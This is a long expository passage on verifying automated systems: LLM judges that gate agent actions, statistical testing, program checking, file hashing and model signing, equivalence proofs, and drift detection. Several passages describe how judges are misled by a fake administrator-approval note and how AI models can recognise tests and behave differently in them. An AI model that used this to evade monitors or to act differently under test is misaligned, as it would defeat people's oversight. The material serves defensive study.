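For a rule such as the one about personal data, a gate can use another language model to score the risk of each proposed action, then block actions that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Ray shows that the information available to the scoring model limits how good this trade-off can be, however that information is processed.

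Even with a low miss rate, the chance of missing at least one violation grows with the number of attempts. If a judge misses 1 per cent of violations, independently each time, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is about 63 per cent. The payment counter never misses a violation, so repeated attempts do not raise the chance of one getting through.

Ray tested 23 judges on 97 ordinary instructions and 35 attack instructions from AgentDojo. When Ray set the thresholds to keep misses below 5 per cent, every judge blocked everything. This was probably due more to the small sample than to the judges. Ray set each threshold using half of the attacks, 17 or 18 examples, and the method needs at least 19 to guarantee a miss rate of 5 per cent. With a target of 10 per cent, a judge based on the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1 per cent of the attacks but blocked 78 per cent of the ordinary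 instructions.

An attacker can also try to mislead the judge. Ray added a short note to the attack instructions claiming that an administrator had approved them. At a fixed threshold, the share of attacks missed then rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

Ray also ran an agent with a gate in place, 949 times in each condition. A strict judge reduced the number of successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78 per cent of the agent's calls, and task success fell from 25.4 to 18.0 per cent. A more lenient judge blocked 12 per cent of calls, but 30 attacks still succeeded, and the drop from 45 could be due to chance.

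Blocking a call changes what the agent does next, which can create new opportunities for attack. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 29 attacks succeeded only without the lenient judge, but 22 succeeded only with it. So we can't tell from scores on recorded runs how well such a gate will work in use. The payment counter, by contrast, enforces the limit whatever the program tries next.

### Not seeing and not computing

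Hamlen and colleagues distinguish two reasons a monitor can fail, which people often confuse. The monitor may not observe the relevant events, or it may observe them but be unable to compute whether they break the rule.

If the payment program can reach the account through a connection that bypasses the monitor, the company has to close that connection or monitor it too, because improving the existing monitor won't help. If the program sends a script and the monitor has all of it but can't determine what it will do, the company has to choose a rule that the monitor can check, monitor the script when it runs, or accept some errors. Recording more of the program's actions won't help in this case, because the monitor already has the whole script.

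One of Ray's experiments with judges shows both kinds of failure. It used 123 pairs of identical tool calls, with the instruction for one call coming from the user and the instruction for the other coming from text that a tool had returned. A judge given only the call can do no better than guess which one is unauthorised. When Ray also gave the judges the source of the instruction, one with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call the higher risk score in about 97 per cent of the pairs. One with 3 billion parameters did so in 56 per cent. The smallest, with half a billion, stayed at 50 per cent, although it had the same information as the other two.

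## Testing behaviour on a sample of inputs

Before relying on the program, the company can also run it on some input files and check each trace against the limit. This requires neither the program's code nor any control over its payments. If the program overpays on a test file, that proves it is faulty.

Passing every test shows nothing about how a program will behave on files that were not tested. Given a correct program and any list of test files, one can add an instruction to pay 501 dollars whenever the input is not on the list. The new program passes every test and overpays on every other file. *Conformance Testing* (Gargantini, 2005) makes the same point about machines in general, that one can build a faulty machine to pass any given set of tests. A tester who wants to draw conclusions beyond the tested files therefore has to assume something about the program or about how it will be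 used.

### Programs with few states

Suppose the company's payments go through a small component that requires a manager's approval for each one. The component has two inputs, "approve" and "pay", and should behave as follows:

| State | On "approve" | On "pay" |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | output "noted", go to Ready | output "refused", stay in Locked |
| Ready | output "noted", stay in Ready | output "paid", go to Locked |

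The component starts in the Locked state. A second approval before a payment has no effect, so approvals don't accumulate. The tester can restart the component and see its outputs, but not its state.

Assume that the component is deterministic, doesn't change during testing and has at most two states. Three tests, each beginning with a restart, then settle whether it is correct:

| Inputs | Correct outputs |
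|---|---|
| pay, pay | refused, refused |
| approve, pay, pay | noted, paid, refused |
| approve, approve, pay | noted, noted, paid |

A component that passes the tests refuses a payment at the start but makes one after an approval, so it must be in different states at those two points. It has only these two states, so its response to "pay" always shows which one it was in. In "pay, pay", the second refusal shows that the component stayed in Locked. In "approve, pay, pay", the payment shows that the approval moved it to Ready, and the refusal shows that the payment moved it back. In "approve, approve, pay", the payment shows that the second approval left it in Ready. The tests therefore confirm all four entries in the table, so the component will behave correctly on input sequences of any length.

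Trying each entry once and checking the outputs would not be enough. The sequence "pay, approve, approve, pay" tries every entry once, but a component that stays in Ready after paying would pass, although it can make any number of payments on one approval. Gargantini gives a three-state machine that produces the right outputs on a sequence of this kind even though every transition leads to the wrong state.

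Edward Moore began the study of such experiments in 1956, and *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) turned them into a general method. For each entry in the table, the tester finds an input sequence that ends by carrying out that entry. The tester then finds a set of sequences whose outputs tell any two states apart (in the example, "pay" is enough) and runs each sequence of the first kind followed by each of the second. Peleska (2008) counts Chow's result among the first proofs that finitely many tests can show that two machines are equivalent.

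Chow was checking designs against written specifications, and tried the method by hand on three systems. One was a module of a process-control system with five states and four inputs. It needed 48 test sequences, which revealed an error that testing every transition, or even every pair of consecutive transitions, could have missed.

The conclusion fails if the component has more states than the tester assumed. Suppose a programmer lets the component remember up to two approvals, so that two approvals allow two payments. This version has three states and still passes all three tests. To allow for one extra state, Chow's recipe also tries every input before the final "pay". This gives six tests, after dropping any that are the beginning of a longer one. One of them, "approve, approve, pay, pay", exposes the fault.

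Each additional state multiplies the number of tests by roughly the number of possible inputs. Yannakakis (2006) shows why with an example he credits to Moore, a machine that works like a combination lock. Only one sequence of inputs opens it, and any mistake sends it back towards the start. With d inputs and n states, the tester may have to try d^(n−1) combinations, which is a million for ten inputs and seven states.

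Enforcing the payment limit itself takes only 501 states, one for each possible total, if requests are for 1 to 500 dollars and the only other input is the start of a new day. The tester can bring the program to any total with at most one payment, apply each of the 501 inputs, and find the new total by requesting one dollar at a time until the program refuses. This takes about 251,000 tests. Allowing for one extra state in the program raises the number to about 126 million, and allowing for two raises it to about 63 billion.

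The bound on the number of states is hard to justify. The size of the computer's memory doesn't give a useful bound, because even a small memory allows far too many states. Testers can't infer the bound from outputs either, because a hidden combination of inputs has no visible effect until somebody enters it. Chow leaves the estimate to human judgement. In practice, it has to come from knowledge of how the component was built, and it is most credible for small components such as protocol handlers and control logic.

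### Random samples from the conditions of use

For a program with too many states, the tester can choose input files at random, with the same probabilities as they will have in use. Let p be the probability that a file chosen in this way makes the program overpay. The program passes one test with probability 1 − p. If the tester chooses the files independently, it passes n tests with probability

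(1 − p)^n.

If a program overpays on one file in 10,000, then tests on 10,000 randomly chosen files miss the fault with probability 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 per cent. To detect the fault with 95 per cent probability, the tester needs n tests, where 0.9999^n is at most 0.05. This means n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999, or about 30,000.

The tester usually does not know the failure rate p and must infer what they can from n passed tests. The chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)^n, so the tester can reject, with 95 per cent confidence, any p that makes this chance less than 0.05. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so this rules out failure rates above about 3/n. After 30,000 passed tests, the bound is about 1 in 10,000. For 99 per cent confidence, it is about 4.6/n.

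The 95 per cent figure describes the testing method. A program whose failure rate exceeds the bound would pass all the tests less than 5 per cent of the time. The figure is not the probability that this particular program's failure rate is below the bound, which also depends on how likely it was, before testing, that the rate exceeded the bound.

These formulas do not depend on the length of the program or the number of possible files. They apply equally to a program whose compliance nobody can prove, as long as the question is what it does within the length of a test run. Undecidability is no obstacle because the tester claims only that failures are rare, not that there are none. Pérez-Acle's simulations of short test runs, described earlier, sampled programs, whereas here the program is fixed and the tester samples its inputs.

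How useful a bound is depends on how many files the program processes. At 1,000 files a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means an overpayment about every ten days. If the company wants the chance of any overpayment in a year of 365,000 files to be below 1 per cent, the failure rate has to be below about 1 in 36 million. Establishing that takes about 110 million tests without a failure, which is 300 times as many files as the program will process in the year.

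If a test fails and a programmer corrects the fault, the count of passed tests goes back to zero. The earlier tests ran on a different program, and the correction may have introduced a new fault.

### Rates too low to test

The amount of testing required becomes impractical for systems on which many lives depend. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered requirements for systems such as aircraft controls, where the permitted chance of failure may be one in a billion. If that is the permitted rate per hour, the 3/n rule requires three billion hours of testing without a failure. This would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the system, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

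Butler and Finelli's own example is ten times stricter, allowing a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement will run for about ten billion hours, on average, before it fails. That is more than a million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli note that budgets rarely allow for more than ten copies.

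One proposed way around the problem is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers remove faults. In one experiment, the share of inputs on which a program failed fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the ten-hour requirement after 23 repairs. But at ten inputs a second, the last of these faults alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

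The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority's output for each input. If each version is wrong on one input in a million, and the versions fail independently, two will be wrong together on only about three inputs in a trillion. However, people who solve the same problem tend to make mistakes in the same places. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs and found far more coinciding errors than would occur if the versions failed independently.

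Testing can't establish that versions of a program fail independently at the level required. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true figure were once in ten million, a thousand times worse, 100 years of testing would probably still show no joint failure, and the engineers might wrongly take this as support for independence.

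The problem is less severe for a program that receives few inputs and can process each one quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day, testing one every tenth of a second cuts the expected wait for a failure in their example from over a million years to 1.3 years. Much business software fits this description, but a flight-control program handles ten or more inputs every second of the flight.

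Littlewood reaches a similar conclusion in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calling the levels of reliability that one can scientifically justify "relatively modest". The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding safety level, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way. Even so, an aircraft's software may well fail less than once in a billion hours, but believing so needs evidence besides tests, such as the proofs that Astrée produced for the Airbus A340.

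### Checking the answer instead of the program

Sometimes it is possible to check each answer as the program produces it, without having established anything about the program. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed a general theory of this, known as program checking. Their checker deals with a program that is supposed to compute some mathematical function. It receives the program and one input, and may run the program on that input and on others. It has to meet two conditions, except with a very small probability of error:

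- if the program is correct on every input, the checker accepts
- if the program's answer on the given input is wrong, the checker rejects

If the answer is right but the program is faulty on other inputs, the checker may either accept the answer or report the program as faulty. Blum and Kannan also require the checker's own work to take less time than the program does, so it can't simply recompute the answer.

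Rūsiņš Freivalds had already published a good example in 1977. Suppose a program multiplies two square tables of numbers, or matrices, A and B, and returns a matrix C. The checker chooses a column r of zeros and ones at random, computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and compares this with Cr. If C is the true product, the two always agree. For example, let

```
A = 1 2     B = 5 6     C = 19 22
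    3 4         7 8         43 51
```

The bottom right entry of C is wrong, because 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. There are four possible choices of r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | agree |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | agree |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | differ |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | differ |

If C is not the product AB, at least half of the possible vectors r of 0s and 1s reveal the error, whatever the size of the matrices. The difference D = AB − C has at least one nonzero entry. Once every element of r is chosen except the one that multiplies this entry, switching that last element from 0 to 1 changes one number in Dr by the value of the entry. At least one of the two values therefore leaves that number nonzero, which means that A(Br) and Cr differ.

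The checker can repeat this with fresh random columns. A wrong answer has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications, while 20 rounds of checking take 60 million.

The checker makes the random choices here, so the guarantee holds for every pair of matrices, however rare, and requires no assumption about the conditions of use. But the checker must keep r secret until the program has returned C. A program designed to cheat could, if given r = (1, 0) in advance, return the wrong matrix above and pass.

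A checker can also test an answer against the program's answers on other inputs. Suppose a program reports that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The checker picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels, and runs the program to find out whether the shuffled copy matches the first network. If the networks are different, a correct program gives the right answer every time. If they are the same, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which one the checker picked, so the program's answer agrees with the checker's choice only half the time. Twenty rounds again leave less than one chance in a million of accepting a wrong answer.

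Program checking works only when the task has a precise correct answer and a suitable check exists. The counter from the previous section can check the payment limit, but no such check exists for whether a payment was a sensible use of the company's money. Even where a check exists, accepting one answer doesn't show that the next will be correct, so the checker has to run every time.

### When conditions of use change

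The main objection to sampling is that the company may use the program on files unlike those it was tested on. New customers arrive, and December's files may be quite different from June's. Butler and Finelli note that their formulas assume a constant probability of failure, and that a changing probability would require even more testing.

If the mix of files changes only to a limited extent after testing, a weaker guarantee still holds. The failure rate is the total probability of the files on which the program fails. If no file becomes more than ten times as likely as it was during testing, this total can't grow more than tenfold, so a bound of 1 in 10,000 becomes 1 in 1,000. There is no such bound for files that could never have come up in the tests, such as the first files in a new currency.

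The tester can also sample important kinds of file separately. If year-end files make up 1 per cent of use, 30,000 random tests will include only about 300. The bound for year-end files alone is then 1 in 100. To lower it to 1 in 10,000, the tester has to run 30,000 year-end files.

### When somebody chooses the inputs

A low failure rate in ordinary use does not protect against an attacker who is looking for the failures. Suppose the program overpays only on files that contain a particular 20-digit number. Random testing will almost certainly never find this, but somebody who knows the number can submit a file containing it every day and cause an overpayment each time, so the failure rate under attack may be close to 100 per cent.

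Testers can act as attackers and search for inputs that cause trouble. Finding one proves that the program has a fault, but a failed search shows only how hard the search was for those testers, which may be a poor guide to how hard it would be for a more skilled or more patient attacker.

A better approach is to use methods whose guarantees cover every input, such as a proof or a gate that counts payments before sending them. Freivalds's check covers individual answers, with a small chance of error.

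For some functions, we can use a program that is correct on most inputs to get the right answer for any input with high probability. Suppose a program should multiply numbers by a fixed constant and return the remainder after division by some number m. To compute the answer for x, we choose a random r between 0 and m − 1, run the program on x + r and on r, and subtract the second answer from the first (all modulo m). Each of the two inputs is uniformly random on its own, whatever x is. If the program is wrong on at most 1 per cent of inputs, the result for any x is therefore right with a probability of at least 98 per cent. Repeating the procedure with a new r each time and taking the most common result makes an error much less likely. Choosing x gives an attacker no advantage as long as r stays secret. The method relies on the simple structure of multiplication, which a program that decides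 which invoices to pay lacks.

### When the program can recognise a test

Random sampling also assumes that the program fails as often in use as it does in tests. This may be false even if the test files are typical, because the program could detect a test in other ways, such as by checking whether its payments go to a real bank. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and turned on the full exhaust controls only during them. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

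Modern AI models can often pick up clues that distinguish a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts on which nine leading models scored up to 0.83 at telling the two apart, and up to 0.95 when the transcripts showed agents at work (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). This undermines the assumption that failure rates are the same in tests and in real use. It doesn't prove that they differ, because a model that can recognise a test may still behave the same way in it.

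More tests of the same kind won't help, because a program that never overpays when it recognises a test will pass every test it recognises. The tester can try to remove the clues, for example by replaying real files through the same connections the program uses in normal operation, but it is hard to be sure none are left.

The company can avoid the problem by keeping the trace of every real run and later inspecting a random sample. The program can't behave specially in the inspected runs, because the company chooses them only after they finish. If 3,000 randomly chosen runs are clean, the 3/n rule gives a bound of 1 in 1,000 on the share of bad runs during that period. A computer can check every trace for the payment limit, so sampling is worthwhile mainly when a person has to judge each run. However, sampling finds an overpayment only after it has happened, and the bound doesn't cover a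 program that starts overpaying next year.

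## Detecting changes in code and model files

A proof or a test record applies only to the version of the program that somebody examined. If a programmer or an intruder edits the payment program, the company can't assume the earlier results still hold. The company can detect such edits by comparing the current program with a baseline, a version it recorded earlier.

The company may want to know whether the files are the same, whether the two versions behave the same, or whether a change does any harm. An algorithm can always answer the first question. The other two can be answered for many pairs of programs, but no algorithm can answer either of them for every pair.

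### Comparing files by their hashes

Two files are the same if they have the same length and agree in every byte. Checking this directly requires a full copy of the baseline, which is inconvenient when a large file sits on thousands of computers. A hash function avoids this by turning a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The company computes the hash of the baseline once, stores it somewhere safe, and compares it with the hash of the current file at each check.

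If two files have different SHA-256 hashes, the files differ. Different files can also share a hash, because there are infinitely many possible files and only 2^256 hashes. But the chance that two different files match by accident is about one in 10^77, and nobody has published two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

A simple checksum protects against accidents but not against attackers. Suppose the checksum is the sum of all the digits in the file, and the file contains "limit 500" and "version 7". An attacker who changes these to "limit 900" and "version 3" leaves the sum at 12. Cryptographers design hash functions such as SHA-256 to make such compensating changes infeasible to find. Nobody has proved that they are, and older functions have failed. In 2004 researchers found different files with the same MD5 hash, and the makers of the Flame spyware later used this weakness to make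 their code appear to come from Microsoft.

### Why no algorithm detects every virus

Integrity checking, or looking for changes in files, developed partly in response to an undecidability result about computer viruses. Fred Cohen, who began the scientific study of viruses, defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by inserting a copy of itself, possibly altered, into them. In November 1983 he wrote one in eight hours and tested it, with permission, on a shared Unix computer. Each of the five attacks gave him full control of the system in under an hour (Cohen, 1987, *Computer Viruses*).

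Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether it is a virus. His argument adapts the halting problem proof by replacing halting with infecting. A program can run any proposed detector on its own text and infect another program only if the detector classifies it as not a virus, so the detector is wrong either way. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review similar results for other malware analysis tasks, such as detecting programs that misbehave only when triggered.

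Cohen notes, however, that some detection scheme exists for any given virus. His example virus begins every infected file with the line 1234567, so a scanner can refuse to run files that start this way. An attacker who knows about the scanner can evade it just by changing the line to 123456. A virus can also insert random statements into each new copy of itself, so no two copies look alike and a list of known viruses is of little use.

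Even with a perfect virus detector, the company would not know which programs are harmful. By Cohen's definition, a compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus. So is a program that spreads by compressing other programs to save disk space, even if it prompts the user for permission each time.

### Detecting modification instead

A virus has to modify a program to infect it, so one can detect an infection by looking for modifications, without determining whether the added code is a virus. Cohen (1985), in *A Complexity Based Corruption Detection Mechanism*, proposed that programs carry cryptographic checksums and test themselves for illicit changes. This method catches previously unseen viruses, but it also reports every legitimate update that hasn't been recorded.

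Self-testing is vulnerable to a virus placed at the start of a program, because the virus runs before the test and can interfere with the test or the information it relies on. Cohen suggested hiding the tests at varying places in the code, which makes them harder to find, but some runs may then skip them.

A separate program can do the checking instead. *A First Generation Technical Viral Defense*, a declassified American government document, describes a system that recomputes a file's checksum, compares it with a stored value and protects the stored values as carefully as the password file. In 1992 Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford at Purdue University released Tripwire, which made this approach popular on Unix computers. Tripwire records the hashes and other attributes of chosen files in a database, which the administrator can keep on a read-only disk. It later compares the files with the database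 and reports any that have been added, removed or altered. The administrator specifies which changes to expect, so that a growing log file doesn't raise an alarm, and judges whether each reported change was legitimate.

Bontchev (1992), in *Possible Virus Attacks Against Integrity Programs and How to Prevent Them*, calls integrity programs one of the most powerful methods of detecting viruses, but not a universal one. These programs rely on the operating system to read files. A virus that appeared in 1989 exploited this by supplying the clean version of an infected file when another program read it, while the computer still ran the infected version. An administrator can get around such a virus by starting the computer from a separate, trusted disk before checking.

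### Signing AI models

Developers now apply the same method to AI models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they can take up hundreds of gigabytes. In April 2025 Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released the first stable version of a tool for signing models, which Google announced in *Taming the Wild West of ML* (2025). The tool computes a hash for every file in the model, and the publisher digitally signs the list of hashes. A user checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. An intruder who alters the weights can also alter the list, but can't produce the publisher's signature for the new list.

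A signed file doesn't show which model a distant server is running. Remote attestation can provide evidence of which one is, using a processor with its own signing key. The processor hashes the software as it loads, then signs the hash, which the user compares with the published one. The user has to trust the processor's maker, and the evidence covers only what the processor hashed.

### What a matching hash leaves open

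A match establishes that a file has the same contents as the baseline, but the company may have recorded the wrong files. Suppose the payment program reads its daily limit from a settings file:

```
daily_limit = 500
```

Suppose somebody changes the daily payment limit in a program's settings from 500 dollars to 5,000. The program's code and its hash stay the same, but the program can now pay up to 5,000 dollars a day. The company should therefore also hash the settings, the libraries the program uses and anything else that affects payments. For a language model, this includes the operator's standing instructions, because they can change the model's behaviour while its weights stay the same.

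Some files, such as the list of blocked accounts, have to change in normal use. Cohen proposed in 1985 that a single program make all the changes to shared data of this kind. This updating program also checks the stored data, and every program that uses the data checks the updating program. An authorised user can still enter a bad change through the updating program.

Conversely, a harmless change can alter the hash. The section on static analysis includes a rewritten version of the payment program that computes the new total before testing it. Both versions make the same payments, but their hashes differ. Adding a comment to the code also changes the hash, as does saving a model's weights in a different file format, even if every number stays the same.

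The baseline may also have been bad from the start. If the original program overpays, a program that matches it has the same fault. If somebody planted a hidden behaviour in a model during training, the publisher's signature will be valid for the corrupted weights. In Cohen's experiment, the virus arrived inside a new program for displaying the structure of the file system, so there was no earlier version to compare it with.

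### Why equal behaviour is undecidable

When the hashes differ, the company may want to know whether the two versions still behave the same. No algorithm can decide this for every pair of programs. Such an algorithm could determine whether any program ever produces output by comparing it with one that never does, and Rice's theorem rules that out.

Cohen proves directly that no algorithm can decide whether any two programs are equivalent. Suppose an algorithm D could. We write two programs, P1 and P2, that each run D on the pair. If D returns "equivalent", P1 prints 1 and P2 prints 0. If D returns "different", neither prints anything. D is wrong either way. Cohen's P1 and P2 are two versions of the same virus, so the problem remains undecidable even when one program produced both versions.

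If both programs always finish and return an answer, it is easier to show that they differ than that they always agree. We can run both on the first input, then on the second, and so on. If their answers ever differ, we will find an input where they do after finitely many runs, and anyone can confirm the difference by running both programs on that input.

No procedure can confirm equivalence for every pair of equivalent programs, even if it only has to handle programs that always halt. Take any machine M and a program that, given a number n, runs M for n steps and returns 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program is equivalent to one that always returns 0 exactly when M never halts. A procedure that could confirm every such equivalence could therefore detect every machine that runs forever, which no procedure can do.

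If a program might never return an output, it can be impossible to confirm even that its behavior differs from another program's, as with the earlier program that leaked a secret exactly when M never halted.

### Proving that two versions agree

Programmers often compare two versions of a program by regression testing, which means running both on the same test inputs and looking for different outputs. Ofer Strichman and Benny Godlin developed regression verification, which aims to prove that the outputs agree on every input. They point out in *Regression Verification* that the problem becomes tractable if one gives up completeness, which means that some equivalent versions fail the check.

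The method doesn't need a specification, because the old version serves as one. Godlin and Strichman write in *Regression verification* that the comparison splits naturally into small parts and that the similarity of the versions supplies the invariant needed for most loops. The work therefore depends more on how much has changed than on the size of the program.

The tool first pairs each function in the old version with its counterpart in the new one and turns loops into functions that call themselves. It then works upwards from the functions that call no others. For each pair, it tries to prove that equal inputs give equal outputs. If it succeeds, it replaces every call to either function with a call to the same unknown function, assuming only that equal inputs to this function give equal outputs.

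Suppose the payment program adds up the first n payments of the day with this function, where `amount(n)` looks up the n-th payment:

```
old version:
    total(n):
        if n == 0: return 0
        return total(n - 1) + amount(n)

new version:
    total(n):
        if n == 0: return 0
        return amount(n) + total(n - 1)
```

The tool has already matched `amount`, so it replaces `amount` with an unknown function A and the inner calls to `total` with an unknown function T. When n isn't 0, the old version returns T(n − 1) + A(n), and the new one returns A(n) + T(n − 1). These are equal whatever T and A are, and when n is 0 both versions return 0. The proof covers lists of any length, but the tool only had to compare two short programs without loops, which is decidable.

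Assuming that the inner calls agree does not make the proof circular, because the proof works by induction. If a call finishes, its innermost call must have returned without calling `total` again, and there the two versions agree. It follows that they agree on the call enclosing that one, and so on out to the original call.

The method can fail when the two versions make different inner calls. Suppose the new version handles two payments at a time, so that `total(n)` calls `total(n - 2)` while the old version still calls `total(n - 1)`. The tool then has to compare T(n − 1) with T(n − 2), but it has no information about how they relate. Replacing the old version's inner call with a copy of the function's body solves this, because both versions then call `total(n - 2)`. *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (Sayedoff and Strichman, 2022)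 shows how to find such replacements automatically, including for functions with several inner calls. It also gives a case where no replacement helps, in which one version adds up a list from the beginning and the other from the end.

The usual definition of equivalence requires equal outputs only when both versions finish. A new version that runs forever on a payment request can therefore count as equivalent to an old version that paid it. To rule this out, the company has to prove separately that the new version finishes whenever the old one does.

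This definition also fails for programs that can give different outputs on the same input, for example because several parts run at once and their timing varies. Chaki, Gurfinkel and Strichman (2012) note that under it, such a program is not equivalent to itself. One has to compare the sets of possible outputs instead.

If the proof fails, the tool may have found a real difference, which may be a mistake or intended. Strichman and Godlin leave the user to decide which, and warn that a single change can produce far too many differing inputs to approve one by one. If the proof succeeds, the new version may still contain any fault the old one had.

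### Comparing two neural networks

Developers often compress a neural network so it runs on smaller devices, for instance by rounding its weights or removing connections. They usually test the compressed network on examples, which can't show that it stays close to the original on every input.

In the simplest neural networks, each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and replaces negative results with zero. These networks always finish running, and it is decidable whether two of them choose the same category for every input in a given region. But *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proves that this problem is coNP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long on the hardest cases.

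Analysing each network separately works badly, for the same reason that separate intervals failed on the payment program. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) illustrates this with the functions 2.1x and 2x, where x lies between −1 and 1. Their values lie in [−2.1, 2.1] and [−2, 2], so an analyser using only these intervals must allow for a difference of up to 4.1, because the intervals don't record that both functions receive the same x. The true difference is 0.1x, which is never more than 0.1.

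ReluDiff compares two networks by pairing each unit in one with its counterpart in the other and bounding the difference between them, layer by layer. If the final bound is too wide, it tries some inputs to look for a real violation. If it finds none, it divides the input region and analyses the parts separately. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, when it runs out of time or memory, "unknown".

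As a basic test, Paulsen and colleagues compared a network with an exact copy of itself. ReluDiff proved in less than a second that the outputs were the same. One of the existing tools could not prove this, and another had not finished after several hours. Of 842 properties of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, reading handwritten digits and recognising human activities, ReluDiff proved 745, and no other tool proved more than 413.

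Teuber and colleagues improved the method by describing the differences more precisely. On networks that classify particle jets for CERN, from which developers had removed connections, their tool VeryDiff had a median speedup of more than 300 times over α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. However, tracking differences did not help to prove that two networks always choose the same category, because even a tiny difference in the outputs can change the result when two categories are nearly tied. Teuber and colleagues therefore propose requiring the networks to agree only where the classification is confident enough. Under this weaker requirement, VeryDiff certified 327 per cent more cases than α,β-CROWN. The guarantee does not cover inputs on which the classification is uncertain, where compression could easily change the result.

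A developer who has proved that the original network follows some rule may want to prove the same for the compressed one. *MUC-G4 (2025)* describes a way to reuse parts of the first proof. Reuse worked better after rounding weights than after removing connections, because rounding mostly preserved which units were active.

Researchers have also applied difference tracking to two runs of one network, to show that similar inputs give similar outputs. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 817 problems. When their analysis needs more precision, it treats positive and negative differences between the runs as separate cases. It solved more problems than methods that split cases by the values in a single run, but it can still raise false alarms. Running the network on the two suspect inputs shows whether an alarm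 is real.

These benchmarks use networks far smaller than today's language models. For large models, researchers have worked on the narrower question of whether two pieces of software correctly carry out the same model's computation. One approach compares their intermediate results, with a tolerance for rounding errors, but *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models (2026)* points out that this gives only empirical evidence. Other tools try to prove equality by rewriting one computation into the other, step by step. These tools can detect mistakes made when moving a model to new software, but they don't show that retraining has left the model's behaviour unchanged.

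### Checking each change for faults

Most changes to a program are meant to alter its behaviour, so the company needs to know whether a change introduces a fault, rather than whether the old and new versions are equivalent. No algorithm can determine for every change whether it introduces a fault, because a change can turn a program that does nothing into the program R from the proof of Rice's theorem.

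Static analysis can still find many harmful changes. Facebook's analyser Infer looks for mistakes such as using a missing value or failing to close a file. It summarises what each function needs and does, and uses the summary to analyse the functions that call it. When a programmer submits a change, Infer can reuse the summaries of functions that the change doesn't affect. This makes it fast enough to check a change to a program with millions of lines while colleagues are still reviewing the change.

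*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) reports that the timing of bug reports strongly affected whether programmers acted on them. At first, Infer analysed the whole program overnight and the team sent programmers lists of possible bugs, almost none of which they fixed. When Infer instead reported problems during the review of each change, they fixed over 70 per cent. The analysis and its rate of false alarms were the same, but the programmers still had the code in mind and didn't have to interrupt other work.

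The fix rate measures how often programmers acted on a report, not how many faults Infer missed. Facebook's engineers accept some misses to keep the tool fast and its reports useful. Infer also detects only the kinds of mistake it was built to find. A change that raises the payment limit from 500 to 5,000 dollars contains no such mistake, so an analyser can report it only if somebody supplies the company's rule.

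## Detecting changes in behaviour from outside

Hashing files and proving two versions equivalent both require access to the program. A company that uses a language model over the internet usually has neither the model's weights nor the software that runs it. It can only send prompts and read the answers, and the provider may change the model at any time.

Most hosted models choose their words partly at random, so an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt, and one different answer doesn't prove that the model has changed. The auditor therefore has to compare how often each answer comes up. The auditor chooses a set of prompts, sends each one many times and stores the answers as a baseline. Later, the auditor sends the same prompts again with the same settings and uses a two-sample test to check whether both sets of answers could have come from one distribution, meaning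 the same probability for each possible answer.

### A test with one prompt

Suppose the payment program uses a hosted model to decide whether to pay an invoice or refer it to staff. The auditor sends the model one doubtful invoice 100 times, and it returns "pay" 60 times. A month later, the auditor repeats the test with the same invoice, and the model returns "pay" 45 times out of 100.

Some of this difference may be due to chance. If the model answers "pay" with a probability of 60 per cent on both dates, the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of

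√(2 × 100 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 6.9.

A difference of 15 or more, in either direction, then occurs about 4 per cent of the time, so that is the false-alarm rate if the auditor raises an alarm at every such difference. The rate is no higher for other probabilities, because the counts vary most when the probability is near 50 per cent. The drop from 60 to 45 is just large enough to raise an alarm.

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real change, and depends on the size of the change. This test detects a fall in the probability of "pay" from 60 to 40 per cent about 79 per cent of the time, but a fall from 60 to 55 per cent only about 9 per cent of the time. With 1,000 answers on each date and a threshold of 46, the false-alarm rate stays about the same, but the power against the smaller change rises to 58 per cent.

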